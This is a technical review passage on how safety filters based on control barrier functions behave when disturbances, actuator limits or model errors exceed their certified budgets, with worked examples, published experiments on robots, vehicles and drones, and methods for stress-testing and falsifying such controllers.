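The derivation also assumes that the actuators can directly oppose the disturbance, as a car's engine can oppose a headwind. A drone cannot directly oppose a sideways gust, because its rotors push only along its own axis and it has to tilt first. If the assumption holds and the actuators are unlimited, any control barrier function works with the added term. If the assumption fails, the disturbance may change h at some states where the action cannot. Cohen and colleagues handle this by building h in layers. They first choose the acceleration that would keep the drone safe, then subtract a penalty from h for any deviation from the tilt and rate of tilting that this acceleration requires. They tested the method on a pendulum and a drone in simulation.

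### A margin that grows towards the edge

With a constant ε, the filter applies the same extra caution everywhere. Alan and colleagues illustrate the drawback with an example that can be read as one vehicle approaching another. The state consists of the gap and the closing speed, h is the gap minus the closing speed, and the disturbance has size 3. They replace the constant with a function, e^(2h−2), that is small near the edge of the safe set, where the margin is needed, and grows with h. The table shows how far h can fall under each choice and the gap at which the vehicle settles without a disturbance, calculated from their controller's formula. The original controller settles at a gap of 1.

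| ε | Lowest h under the disturbance | Resting gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.225 | 11 |
| e^(2h−2) | −0.20 | 1.4 |

The varying ε gives a slightly tighter bound than the constant 0.1 and keeps a much smaller gap. The theorem requires that ε never decrease as h grows, which ensures the enlarged region is still forward invariant.

They then apply the method to a heavy truck following a car. The truck can brake at up to 6 m/s², and h is the gap minus a safe distance that depends on both speeds. They design the controllers on a simple model and run them in a detailed simulator with an engine, gearbox, tyres and brakes, so the disturbance is everything the simple model leaves out, including delays. The car ahead follows a recording of an emergency stop from 15 m/s, braking at up to 8 m/s².

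Without the added term, the truck avoids a crash but h becomes negative. h also becomes negative with a constant ε of 2.5. With a constant ε of 1.5, h stays positive, but the truck keeps a longer gap even at constant speed, which Alan and colleagues expect would lead other drivers to cut in. With the varying ε, h does not become negative and the truck does not keep the long gap.

However, the theorem doesn't fully explain this success. With the published parameters, when both vehicles travel at 15 m/s and h = 0, the added term alone calls for about 230 m/s² of braking. It already exceeds the truck's limit of 6 m/s² when the gap is 7 m longer than the safe distance. Near h = 0, the rule therefore amounts to braking as hard as possible, whereas the theorem assumes that the truck carries out the whole command. The experiment supports braking early and hard, but it doesn't test the bound.

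### Actuators that are stronger or weaker than the model

A worn motor or a weak battery multiplies the action by some factor σ instead of adding a fixed disturbance. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies which values of σ a filter can tolerate. For the standard filter, which changes the proposed action as little as possible, these values depend on the plant. If the plant drifts towards the edge of the safe set by itself, the filter tolerates any increase in σ but no reduction. If the plant drifts away from the edge and the nominal controller pushes towards it, the filter tolerates a reduction to one half but no increase. It can tolerate the reduction because a weaker actuator weakens both the harmful push and the correction, while the helpful drift stays the same.

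One of their examples shows that the overshoot can grow without limit. The plant is x' = −11.1x − 1 + σu, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the nominal controller is u = 10.1x + 1. At σ = 1 the closed loop is x' = −x, which satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, so the filter never intervenes. If the actuator is 10 per cent too weak (σ = 0.9), x settles at −0.05. If it is 20 per cent too strong (σ = 1.2), the closed loop becomes x' = 1.02x + 0.2. A state that starts at x ≥ 0 then stays there, but one that starts below x = −0.196 falls ever faster.

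A push of 0.5 towards the unsafe side, starting at the edge and lasting just over half a second, is enough to carry the strong plant past that point. The plant keeps falling after the push ends. The filter doesn't intervene, because its condition is satisfied when calculated with σ = 1. The safe set here is only locally stable, so the system returns to it from nearby states but not from all states. Lyu and colleagues warn that in this case a large but bounded disturbance can cause a violation that grows without bound.

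They give two remedies. The first doubles the filter's correction, which makes the controller inverse optimal, meaning that it is optimal for a cost function that the designer works out afterwards. This tolerates any σ from one half upwards, but only if the drift and the nominal controller both push towards the edge. The second enlarges the correction further whenever the drift or the nominal controller pushes away from the edge, so that safety no longer depends on that push. It tolerates the same range of σ in every case, makes the safe set globally stable and, with a further term for disturbances, keeps the system input-to-state safe. This requires greater control effort, which the proofs assume the actuators can supply.

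### When the brakes reach their limit

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². The filter's budget covers a push of up to 0.5 m/s² towards the wall. Under the largest push, the robot slows down at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 2²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.33 m to stop, and the filter treats 1.33 m as enough room. The barrier function is h = 3p − v², where p is the distance to the wall and v is the speed.

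If the real push is 1.0, the robot slows down at only 1.0 m/s² and needs 2.0 m to stop. If it starts braking fully at 1.33 m, it crashes at about 1.15 m/s. At a push of 2.0, full braking only holds the speed constant, and above that the robot speeds up even while braking fully, so it cannot stop at any distance.

| Real push (m/s²) | Room needed at 2 m/s | Impact speed when braking from 1.33 m |
|---|---|---|
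| 0.5 | 1.33 m | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.38 m | 0.37 m/s |
| 0.75 | 1.6 m | 0.82 m/s |
| 1.0 | 2.0 m | 1.15 m/s |
| 1.5 | 4.0 m | 1.63 m/s |
| 2.0 | no distance is enough | 2.0 m/s |

The impact speed is the starting speed times √((D − δ)/(a − δ)), where D is the actual disturbance, δ is the certified budget and a is the braking limit. A square root rises most steeply at zero, so exceeding the budget by just a tenth produces an impact at 18 per cent of the starting speed. The robot with unlimited actuators overshot only in proportion to the excess.

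At 2 m/s, the states between 1.33 m and 2.0 m from the wall are dangerous because they lie inside the certified region, with h between 0 and 2, but no action can prevent a collision under a push of 1.0. Any action the filter passes there is a missed unsafe action. At 1.8 m, with α = 2, the filter lets the robot brake as gently as 1.3 m/s², even though full braking would not prevent a collision.

The filter also misses unsafe actions just outside this band, as happened with the car in the stronger wind. At 2.1 m the robot could still stop, but the filter accepts braking as gentle as 0.85 m/s², and after a tenth of a second of that braking the robot no longer has enough room. The band widens with the size of the push and with the square of the speed. Experiments are needed to determine how often a machine enters it in practice.

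The input-to-state bound can fail here as well. At 2 m/s on the edge of the region, the brakes can satisfy the condition only if ε is at least 8, which corresponds to the budget of 0.5. With ε = 8 and α = 2, the bound is h ≥ −1 for a push of 1.0, but h falls to −1.33 by the time the robot hits the wall. When h passes −1, the condition requires braking at about 2.6 m/s², and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s². Even if the bound had held, it would have allowed an impact at 1 m/s, since h = −1 at p = 0 means v = 1.

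Theorems about input-to-state safety commonly assume no limits on the control input. Xu and colleagues left input limits to future work in 2015, and Cohen and colleagues note that with limits the usual test for a barrier function is necessary but no longer sufficient. More recent papers include these limits but require a further condition. In *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026), the region stays forward invariant as long as the filter can find an allowed input in every cycle.

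A filter can at least detect when no allowed action satisfies its safety constraint. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives a direct test for filters with a single safety constraint and a limit on each actuator. The test distinguishes actuators that are too weak from a solver that failed numerically. However, it uses the filter's own model, so it would still find a safe action for the robot at 1.8 m. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends a method that builds the certified region around fallback policies that respect the input limits. This avoids certifying states from which the modelled brakes are too weak, but it doesn't protect against a push that the model doesn't include.

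For some machines, a budget that limits only the size of the disturbance doesn't guarantee that the filter can always find an allowed action. An action often affects h only through a chain, as when a motor's torque changes an arm's acceleration, which changes its speed and then its position. High-order barrier conditions handle this by differentiating h until the action appears. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows that, when this takes three or more derivatives, the two standard high-order conditions amplify fast fluctuations by a factor that grows with the frequency raised to the number of derivatives. For any input limit, some bounded disturbance therefore requires more than the actuators can supply.

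### Recovery after leaving the region

A robot that has crossed a line on the floor can come back. When h is negative, −αh is positive, so the barrier condition requires h to rise. With no disturbance, the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), so for α = 2 it halves within 0.35 seconds. The robot that settled at −0.15 returns even faster once the push stops, in under half a second, because its filter still allows for a push of 0.2.

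*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) gives a theorem for the case where the barrier condition holds on an open set around the certified region. The function that equals −h outside the region and zero inside it is then a Lyapunov function, so the system is drawn back from nearby states. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (2021), in *High-order Barrier Functions*, prove a similar return for high-order conditions. Xu and colleagues add that the result needs a barrier function that is zero at the region's edge. Some older barrier functions grow to infinity there, so the required action can become unbounded as the system approaches the edge.

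If the failure is a collision, the robot has to recover before it reaches the wall, so the duration of a disturbance matters as well as its size. Suppose the robot is 1.33 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and brakes fully while a push of 1.0 acts on it toward the wall. If the push lasts 0.3 seconds, the robot leaves the certified region but stops with about 6 cm to spare, because nothing opposes the brakes once the push ends. If the push lasts 0.5 seconds, the robot hits the wall at 0.65 m/s.

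Autenrieb (2025), in *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions*, uses a filter to limit the angle of attack of a simulated missile, which is the angle between the missile's axis and the oncoming air. The controller receives a command of 15 degrees, but the limit is 10. In undisturbed flight the filter keeps the angle within the limit, whereas capping the command lets a fast controller overshoot it. Autenrieb then adds a constant disturbance of about 17 degrees per second to the rate at which the angle changes, and smaller ones to the pitching motion and the load. The standard filter no longer keeps the angle within the limit. It also fails when three of the aerodynamic coefficients are wrong by 40, 30 and 10 per cent.

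This doesn't contradict the theorem about return, which assumes that the barrier condition still holds for the real system. A constant disturbance or model error can move the resting point outside the region, just as the push moved the robot's resting point to −0.15.

To fix this, Autenrieb adds a constraint that applies only while h is negative and keeps −h from growing. The missile still crosses the limit briefly, then returns to it, both under the disturbance and with the wrong coefficients. He adds the condition that the fins have enough authority left. He gives no bound on how far outside the limit the missile can go or how long it can stay there, and he tests only one disturbance and one set of wrong coefficients, each at a single flight condition.

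A filter tuned to intervene as little as possible may have no fin speed left when a disturbance arrives. In an undisturbed test with a limit of 15 degrees, the setting that intervened latest drove the fins to their maximum rate of 90 degrees per second. A more cautious setting held the same limit without reaching that rate.

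## How fast does safety fall off in experiments?

For the robot braking towards a wall, we can use algebra to find the states in which the filter passes unsafe actions once the push exceeds the budget. How many runs go through those states also depends on where the nominal controller takes the robot and how the disturbance behaves over time. Researchers therefore run a system many times at increasing perturbation sizes and count the failures.

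### A certified controller beyond its bound

Wang, Wu and Singh ran this test on the pendulum and docking controllers whose bounds they had certified. For each training method and perturbation size, they started runs from 10,000 random states. After every step, a simulated attacker shifted each state variable by up to that size. The attacker used gradient search to look for the shift that most raised the certificate V, which is meant to fall. A run succeeded if it reached the goal within 200 steps without entering the failure set.

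The docking results are below. The shifts are in metres for position and metres per second for speed.

| Training | Certified bound | Success at 0.01 | Success at 0.03 | Success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0094 | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Lipschitz cap | 0.0172 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Extra margin Lδ | 0.0156 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Adversarial | 0.0131 | 100% | 51% | 17% |

The two controllers trained with the Lipschitz cap and the extra margin succeeded in every run at a perturbation size of 0.03, which is 1.7 and 1.9 times their certified bounds. At 0.05, the attacker can change the spacecraft's speed in each one-second step by 60 per cent of what full thrust can, and both controllers still succeeded in more than four runs out of five.

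The adversarially trained controller has a higher certified bound than the ordinary one but succeeded only half as often at shifts of 0.05. Wang, Wu and Singh had trained it against shifts of up to 0.01, and they attribute the drop to adversarial training's known tendency to generalise poorly to attacks larger than those in the training data. The Lipschitz methods keep V from rising steeply, which helps against shifts of any size.

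On the pendulum the ranking is different.

| Training | Certified bound | Success at 0.005 | Success at 0.008 | Success at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 72% | 41% | 39% |
| Lipschitz cap | 0.0084 | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Extra margin Lδ | 0.0033 | 78% | 68% | 69% |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 100% | 100% | 89% |

In the pendulum test, adversarial training did best at the largest shift, 0.01. That shift was only twice the largest one used in training, 0.005, compared with five times in docking, so the pendulum test may not have used shifts large enough to show the drop. The paper's abstract gives the 5.6-fold rise in the certified bound as 4.6 times because it counts only the increase.

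A certified bound is a poor predictor of what happens under perturbations several times its size. In another docking experiment, Wang, Wu and Singh varied the training settings of the Lipschitz method. Three settings produced the same bound of 0.015, but their success rates at a perturbation of 0.05 were 22, 47 and 85 per cent. With the setting that produced the lowest bound, 0.003, every run succeeded at 0.01 but only 11 per cent did at 0.03.

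The attack also misses some of the worst cases. With the extra margin, the pendulum's success rate rose from 68 to 69 per cent when the limit on the shift grew from 0.008 to 0.01. A perfect attack would never be less effective under a larger limit, because every smaller shift is still allowed. The simulated attack maximises V one step at a time, so it can miss a harmful sequence of shifts, and the true worst-case success rates are probably lower than those in the tables. Each rate is also an average over two trained networks, so the 70 per cent for the Lipschitz cap could come from one network that always succeeded and another that succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

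Some of the failures, however, may not be safety violations. The pendulum starts within 0.3 radians of upright, the goal is to get within 0.2, and the failure set begins at 0.6. A run counts as a failure if the attacker keeps the pendulum just outside the goal for 200 steps, even if the pendulum never comes near the failure set. The published rates combine such runs with safety violations, so they measure how often the task fails, which is only an upper limit on how often safety is lost under that attack.

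The certified system here is a complete controller rather than a filter on another controller. It lowers V at every step, which moves the state away from the edge of the certified region. A filter lets the nominal controller steer right up to the edge, so a filtered system would probably spend more time in states where a perturbation above the certified budget is dangerous.

### Random noise and directed pushes

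Wang, Wu and Singh also replaced the attacker with random noise of up to 0.05 in each variable at each step, and every controller in both tasks succeeded in every run. For the ordinary pendulum controller, 0.05 is 33 times the certified bound. The attacker had cut that controller's success rate to 39 per cent with shifts of only 0.01.

Random pushes mostly cancel out. If a controller removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, a constant push of 0.05 per step builds up to a deviation of 0.5, where the correction equals the push. Random pushes of up to 0.05 in either direction produce a typical deviation of about 0.07.

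Classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, show a similar gap. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest harmful change to alter the output of a linear classifier with d input variables. The docking state has four variables, which would give a factor of 2, but an attacker who acts for 200 steps chooses 800 numbers, which would give a factor of about 28. The theorem doesn't cover control systems, so this is an analogy, but it suggests why the gap can be wide even for a system with few variables.

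The same theory covers noise that is partly random. If an attacker can choose freely only within m randomly selected directions out of d, the factor falls to √(d/m), which is 10 when m is one per cent of d. Many physical disturbances are partly random in this way, because a crosswind or a worn tyre keeps pushing in the same direction for minutes.

A test that uses only noise can make a filter look much more robust than it is. *V-OCBF* (2025), which learns barrier functions from recorded data, found only a mild decline in safety when it added noise of up to 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the possible control action on a ground vehicle, with 500 trials at each level. The result doesn't cover a steering system that is permanently 20 per cent off. More random trials may not help much. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues that the computation needed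 to find such weaknesses by random sampling can grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a harder test, training an opponent to cause failures in a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe every time with a learned robust barrier function, in 38 per cent of trials with a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, and in 16 per cent with no filter.

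### The wrong tyre grip

An error in the assumed tyre grip doesn't cancel out over a lap, because a wet road stays wet. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) measured how a filter on a simulated racing car performs when it assumes the wrong grip. The friction coefficient μ is the largest force a tyre can exert along the road divided by the load it carries. At μ = 0.92, the value the paper identified for its test surface, a car can corner at up to about 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity.

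Sahin and colleagues' filter uses a neural network to approximate the reachability value function of a car with eight state variables. The car fails if its centre of gravity leaves the track. In each cycle the filter tests 129 candidate actions and, among those that satisfy a barrier condition, sends the one closest to the driver's request. If none satisfies it, a learned recovery policy takes over. The researchers did not run a verifier on the network, so the evidence for the filter's safety is only empirical.

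The experiments varied the true grip and the assumed grip separately, each over nine values from 0.52 to 1.32, with 30 simulations for each of the 81 combinations. The nominal controller was deliberately detuned so that it drove off the track without a filter.

When the assumed grip was correct, no run failed at any of the nine grip values. The car also stayed on the track when the assumed grip was off by about 0.10 in either direction. At a true grip of 0.92, 40 per cent of runs failed when the assumed grip was 0.20 too low, and 43 per cent failed when it was 0.20 too high. About 90 per cent failed when the error was 0.30 in either direction. With 30 runs per combination, these figures are rough, and a combination with no failures could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

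A filter that assumes too much grip misses unsafe actions, as it did with the unexpected wind in the example of the car at the wall. On a bend with a radius of 15 m, a car with a grip of 0.92 can corner at up to 11.6 m/s. If the filter assumes a grip of 1.12, it treats 12.8 m/s as safe, a speed at which the car slides off the outside of the bend. The filter also intervened less as the assumed grip rose, from 92 per cent of steps at the lowest value to 60 per cent at the highest.

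The failures from assuming too little grip are more surprising, since such a filter should only be overcautious. Extra braking is always safe for the robot at the wall, but a track has an edge on each side, so steering harder away from one edge brings the car closer to the other. Sahin and colleagues report that the filter intervened as though grip were scarce, and that its own commands could take the car off the track. One likely reason is that a steering command sized for slippery tyres turns a car with good tyres more sharply than the filter predicts. Lyu and colleagues' example of an actuator 20 per cent too strong failed in a similar way.

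The recovery policy may also end up in states that were rare in its training. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems* (2025) found this when it compared five separately trained reachability filters. The filter with the largest safety correction did worst. It handed control to its recovery policy so often that 22 per cent of its 50 trials ended in a violation, against 2 per cent for the best filter and 46 per cent with no filter. The recovery policy had been trained mostly on states in which the nominal controller was about to become unsafe, so it did badly when it took over earlier.

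On slippery surfaces, overestimating grip is much worse than underestimating it. At a true grip of 0.72, assuming 0.92 caused failures in 73 per cent of runs, while assuming 0.52 caused them in 17 per cent.

Sahin and colleagues propose making grip an input to the network, so that one network covers every value from 0.4 to 2.0 and the operator supplies the current grip. With the correct value, this network kept the car on the track in every run across that range, including on 11 tracks it had not seen in training. A network trained only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6, and in a third to more than half of the runs at 1.2 and above. On tracks seen in training, the network with the grip input intervened more often than networks trained for a single grip, by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points of all steps, and the car was at most 2 per cent slower.

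This remedy depends on a good estimate of the grip. The sweep of 81 combinations used the flexible network, so it shows the effect of a bad estimate. A second remedy is to evaluate the network for every grip within 10 per cent of the estimate and use the lowest value. This also prevented all failures in tests, but the true grip was always at the centre of the band. Around 0.92, the band extends about 0.09 each way, less than the error the filter already tolerated without it. These tests therefore don't establish whether the band helps when the estimate is wrong.

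The team also tested the filter on a full-size electric car. A professional driver tried to leave the track on dry pavement with a friction of 0.92, while the filter assumed 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 or 1.00. The car stayed on the track in every session. The largest friction error was 0.12, and failures in simulation first appeared at 0.20. The drives therefore support the flat part of the curve but don't test the steep part. Later drives under an autonomous controller revealed an error that a single friction value can't describe. The car's measured acceleration limit differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s², and the gap was largest in the sideways direction that carried the most load.

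### A drone that differs from its model

Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, tested a filter on a small quadcopter, treating the difference between the drone and its simple model as the disturbance. Their filter needs no trained network. In each cycle it simulates a fixed policy five seconds ahead under 64 sampled disturbance sequences and uses the worst outcome as the value of the barrier function. Some of the samples come from the corners of the disturbance set, where the worst case often lies. Because the filter checks only sampled disturbances, it carries no guarantee for the rest. The non-robust version simulates the policy with no disturbance, which is equivalent to a budget of zero.

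The drone flew along six random paths with an obstacle in the busiest part of each. The parameter α sets how quickly the filter lets the drone approach the obstacle. At α = 5, the drone hit the obstacle every time with the non-robust filter and never with the robust one. When Knoedler and colleagues varied α, the non-robust filter prevented collisions only when α was small enough, while the robust filter prevented them at every value they tried.

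A small α makes the filter intervene early, and the extra room absorbs part of the model error. A larger α reduced the overshoot in the robot example because that robot could set its speed instantly, whereas a drone with a large α starts braking late.

The drone experiment compares filter settings but doesn't vary the size of the perturbation. The model error was whatever that drone had, so the flights show that having a budget helped, but not how much error would make the robust filter fail.

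Knoedler and colleagues also simulated a one-fifth-scale car under random noise. Its crash rate was 0.80 with a planner alone, 0.12 with the non-robust filter added and 0.09 with the robust filter instead. The small gain from robustness fits the idea that random noise is an easy test, although the car and the drone differ in many other ways.

### Why the curves have different shapes

The Lipschitz-capped docking controller keeps its full success rate for some distance beyond its certified bound, and then the rate declines. The racing filter's failure rate also stays flat at first, then climbs to about 90 per cent over the next 0.20 of grip error. The drone results cover only two filters, which had opposite outcomes, with no measurements in between.

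*ConDR* (2026) gives more direct evidence on where the decline starts. It trains reachability filters for a pursuit game with built-in safety margins ε of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The test makes the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumes, each by a fraction M. Each filter's collision rate holds steady until M roughly equals ε and then rises, in line with the paper's theorem. The overlap between the filter's safe region and the true one shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) likewise reports that larger assumed disturbance bounds improve observed safety but require more intervention.

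The flat stretch in the racing results may have a similar cause. That filter's budget includes disturbances to the car's rotation and sideways motion, which could absorb a small error in grip.

How quickly safety falls depends heavily on the nominal controller. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) lowers the real friction from 1.0 to 0.85 and then 0.70, while the filter still assumes 1.0. At 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts and the filtered system on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 and the filtered system on 1, whereas the same friction error of 0.30 caused failure about nine times in ten on the racing track. The planner was still safe without a filter on nine layouts at the lowest friction, but the detuned racing controller always left the track, so almost every racing run reached the states where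 an error in the assumed friction matters. With only 16 layouts, the difference between 7 failures and 1 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

An engineer therefore can't apply these failure rates to another machine, or even to the same machine with a different nominal controller. How far perturbations can exceed the bound before failures begin also varies between systems. In Wang, Wu and Singh's experiments, the Lipschitz-capped docking controller succeeded in every run at 1.7 times its bound, while the pendulum controller trained by the same method failed in 30 per cent of runs at 1.2 times its bound.

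The average success rate also hides differences between start states. The attacker responds to each state in much the same way every time, so a success rate of 83 per cent probably means that the controller succeeds reliably from most starts and fails reliably from the rest. A machine that always begins work from one of the starts where the controller fails would fail almost every time.

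## How can the smallest harmful perturbation be found?

The experiments so far fixed the size of a perturbation and counted how often the system failed. A search instead starts from a failure and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it. The certified bound is a lower limit on the size of the smallest harmful perturbation, and any failure found in simulation gives an upper limit. For the docking controllers trained with a Lipschitz cap, the smallest harmful perturbation is between 0.0172, the certified bound, and 0.05, the size at which the simulated attack caused failures.

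### Searching in simulation

Falsification means optimising the disturbance in a simulator until the system fails. It requires a simulator, a safety property, and a cost that measures how close a run came to violating the property (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). For the robot braking towards a wall, the cost can be the smallest distance to the wall during the run, and a disturbance is a list of pushes, one per time step.

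1. Simulate the robot with a first list of pushes and record its closest approach.
2. Change the list a little and simulate again.
3. If the robot came closer, keep the new list. If it did not, keep the new list only with some small probability, which helps the search escape from dead ends.
4. Stop when the robot hits the wall. The list is now a counterexample that anyone can replay.

For more complicated properties, engineers write a formula in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about signals over time. For example, a formula can state that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Each run gets a number that is positive if it satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and near zero in close calls, so the optimiser can search for a violation by minimising this number.

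The search treats the system as a black box, so it works on networks far too large for a verifier. The search is difficult because the space of possible lists grows exponentially with the length of the run.

To find the smallest pushes that cause a failure, an engineer can add a penalty for push size to the search objective. Another way is to lower the limit on each push every time the search finds a failure, and stop when it finds none. Unlike the binary search with a verifier, these methods cannot prove that smaller pushes are safe.

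### The most likely failure

Some failures are possible but too improbable to guide a design. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into another driver's lane at the last moment, and no filter can prevent that collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure, given a probability model of the disturbances. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbance at each step and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. At the end of the run, the program receives a bonus if a failure occurred, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the run missed failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so the most likely failing path has the highest total reward of any failing path.

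For some noise models, the most likely failure is also the one caused by the smallest perturbations. If the perturbations are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, the logarithm of a perturbation's probability falls in proportion to the square of its size. Over a fixed number of steps, the most likely failure is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared perturbations.

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Using 2,000 iterations per encounter, it found near mid-air collisions, as defined above, in 18 of 100 encounters. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first alert. In one of these, the pilot then began to climb as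 instructed from below the other aircraft, so the instruction increased the danger. Other failures required a pilot to fly against the instruction at first, which pilots do not normally do.

The 18 per cent is not a collision rate, because the encounters began in dangerous positions and the program optimised the pilots' moves. In nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in fewer than 2 in 10,000.

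The method can also run two systems side by side and reward the program when only one fails. Lee and colleagues used this to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. An engineer could compare a machine with and without its filter in the same way to find failures that the filter causes. The racing filter that assumed too little grip would be a good candidate for this test.

### Training an opponent

A list of pushes optimised for one run fits only that run. A disturbance policy, by contrast, is a network trained to pick a push for every state. In *ISAACS*, Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022) train this policy together with the fallback policy in simulated games. The disturbance policy must stay within the perturbation budget and tries to push the system into the failure set, which the fallback policy tries to avoid. The usual alternative to this adversarial training is to train in simulations with randomly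 drawn parameters, which aims at good average performance instead of the worst case.

They tested the method on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for a grid solver to compute the true worst disturbance. The learned fallback policy performed well for the most part but still had some failures. The filter therefore doesn't rely on the network's judgement and makes its own check in each cycle, which Hsu and colleagues set out in three steps:

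1. Suppose the car takes the proposed action for one step and then follows the fallback policy, and simulate the resulting path.
2. Compute every position the car could occupy along this path under any disturbance in the budget, given a controller that keeps steering it back to the path.
3. Enlarge these positions by the car's outline. If they touch no obstacle, pass the action. Otherwise, follow the last fallback path that passed the check.

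With this check, the car had no violations under the worst disturbance the solver could find, but it was moderately more cautious than with the optimal filter.

An opponent trained against one controller may be weak against another. Oh and colleagues developed a barrier function that kept a simulated four-legged robot safe in all 50 trials. They point out that a filter can send actions the fallback policy would never choose, so they train another opponent network against many controllers, saved at different stages of several training runs. Given the robot's action, this network chooses where on the torso to push and in which direction, with a force of at most 50 newtons. During operation, the filter uses the network to estimate the worst push instead of solving for it.

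Their theorem covers only opponents whose network weights are close to those of the trained one, so a quite different strategy could be worse. The convergence proof they cite, from *MAGICS* (2024), is also local. It shows that when the opponent learns faster than the controller, training settles at a point where neither gains from a small change. The 50 trials on the robot used the same opponent that the filter consults, so the filter had planned for the pushes it received. A separately trained opponent would have been a harder test. Oh and colleagues did run a harder test on a pendulum, where they computed the most harmful disturbance for each filter on a grid. All 20 runs from the edge of the safe region stayed safe.

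### What an empty search proves

Lee and colleagues write that when adaptive stress testing returns a path without a near collision, it is uncertain whether no near collision was reachable or the algorithm missed one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search of the earlier work with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less computation. An engineer who had used only the tree search would have underestimated the probability of the system's most likely failure.

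If 299 independent runs, with disturbances drawn from a probability model, all end safely, the failure probability under that model is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The general inequality that Corso and colleagues give for this case is looser and needs about 18,400 runs for the same bound. Both results depend on the probability model and leave the worst disturbance unknown. An optimiser's 299 failed attacks don't support the same bound, because its runs are not independent draws.

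### The least effort that causes failure

So, Yu and Fan build the search into the certificate. *LEAP-CBF* defines a value for each state, the least-effort adversarial potential, as the smallest total effort a disturbance needs to cause a failure while a fixed fallback policy is in control:

J(x) is the infimum of ∫ ℓ(d) dt, integrated up to the moment of failure, over all disturbances that bring the system from x into the failure set.

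Here ℓ(d) is the penalty per second for a disturbance d. This penalty is never negative and is zero when d is zero. J is zero on the failure set and infinite where no disturbance can cause a failure.

For the robot and the wall, let the fallback policy brake at 2 m/s² until the robot stands still and then hold it there. Take ℓ(d) = |d|, so that the effort is the total speed, in metres per second, that the pushes would add without the brakes. The cheapest attack is one sudden shove at the start, because speed added early has the most time to carry the robot forward. A robot moving at speed s needs s²/4 metres to stop, so at distance p the shove has to raise the speed to 2√p. That gives

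J = 2√p − v.

At 2 m from the wall and 2 m/s, J is about 0.83 m/s. A real push takes some time and so needs more than J, but a short enough push comes as close to J as we like.

Unlike J, the reachability value V measures the closest approach to the failure set. A car driving away from an obstacle just behind it has little clearance, so V is small, but J is large because a disturbance would have to turn the car around.

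Every state x with J(x) ≥ D is safe under the fallback policy against any disturbance whose total effort stays below D. J(x) is the infimum of total effort over all disturbances that cause a failure from x under that policy, so any such disturbance has a total effort of at least J(x), and therefore at least D.

### Filters with a total budget

The proof covers a system that the fallback policy controls from the start. The simplest way to let a nominal controller work is to switch between the two policies. The filter passes the nominal action while J > D and uses the fallback policy while J ≤ D.

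Suppose the system fails under a disturbance whose total is below D. J was at least D at the start and is zero at the failure, so if J is continuous, there was a last moment when it equalled D. The fallback policy was in control from then on, so by the previous argument the disturbance after that moment must have totalled at least D, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument proves slightly more than So, Yu and Fan claim in their theorem, because only the disturbance's effort during the last uninterrupted stretch under the fallback policy matters. A disturbance whose total effort over an hour far exceeds D still cannot cause a failure if its effort in each such stretch is less than D.

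The switching filter alternates rapidly between the two controllers when J is close to D, so Yu and Fan smooth it with a quadratic program that uses J − D as an ordinary barrier function for the undisturbed plant. This is a valid barrier function because J cannot fall under the fallback policy without a disturbance. If it could, an attacker could wait for it to fall and then cause harm with a smaller disturbance, so J would have been lower to begin with. The fallback action therefore always satisfies the barrier condition. When J drops to D or below, the fallback policy still takes over completely.

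Their second filter has no switch. It keeps a running total A of the effort the disturbance has spent and works with H = J − D + A. In each cycle it solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all u within the input limits, subject to min over d of [∇J·f(x, u, d) + ℓ(d)] ≥ −κH,

where f(x, u, d) is the rate of change of the state and κ is a positive constant. The expression in brackets is the rate at which H changes, so the constraint stops H from becoming negative. As long as A is below D, J is then at least D − A, which is positive, and the system is outside the failure set.

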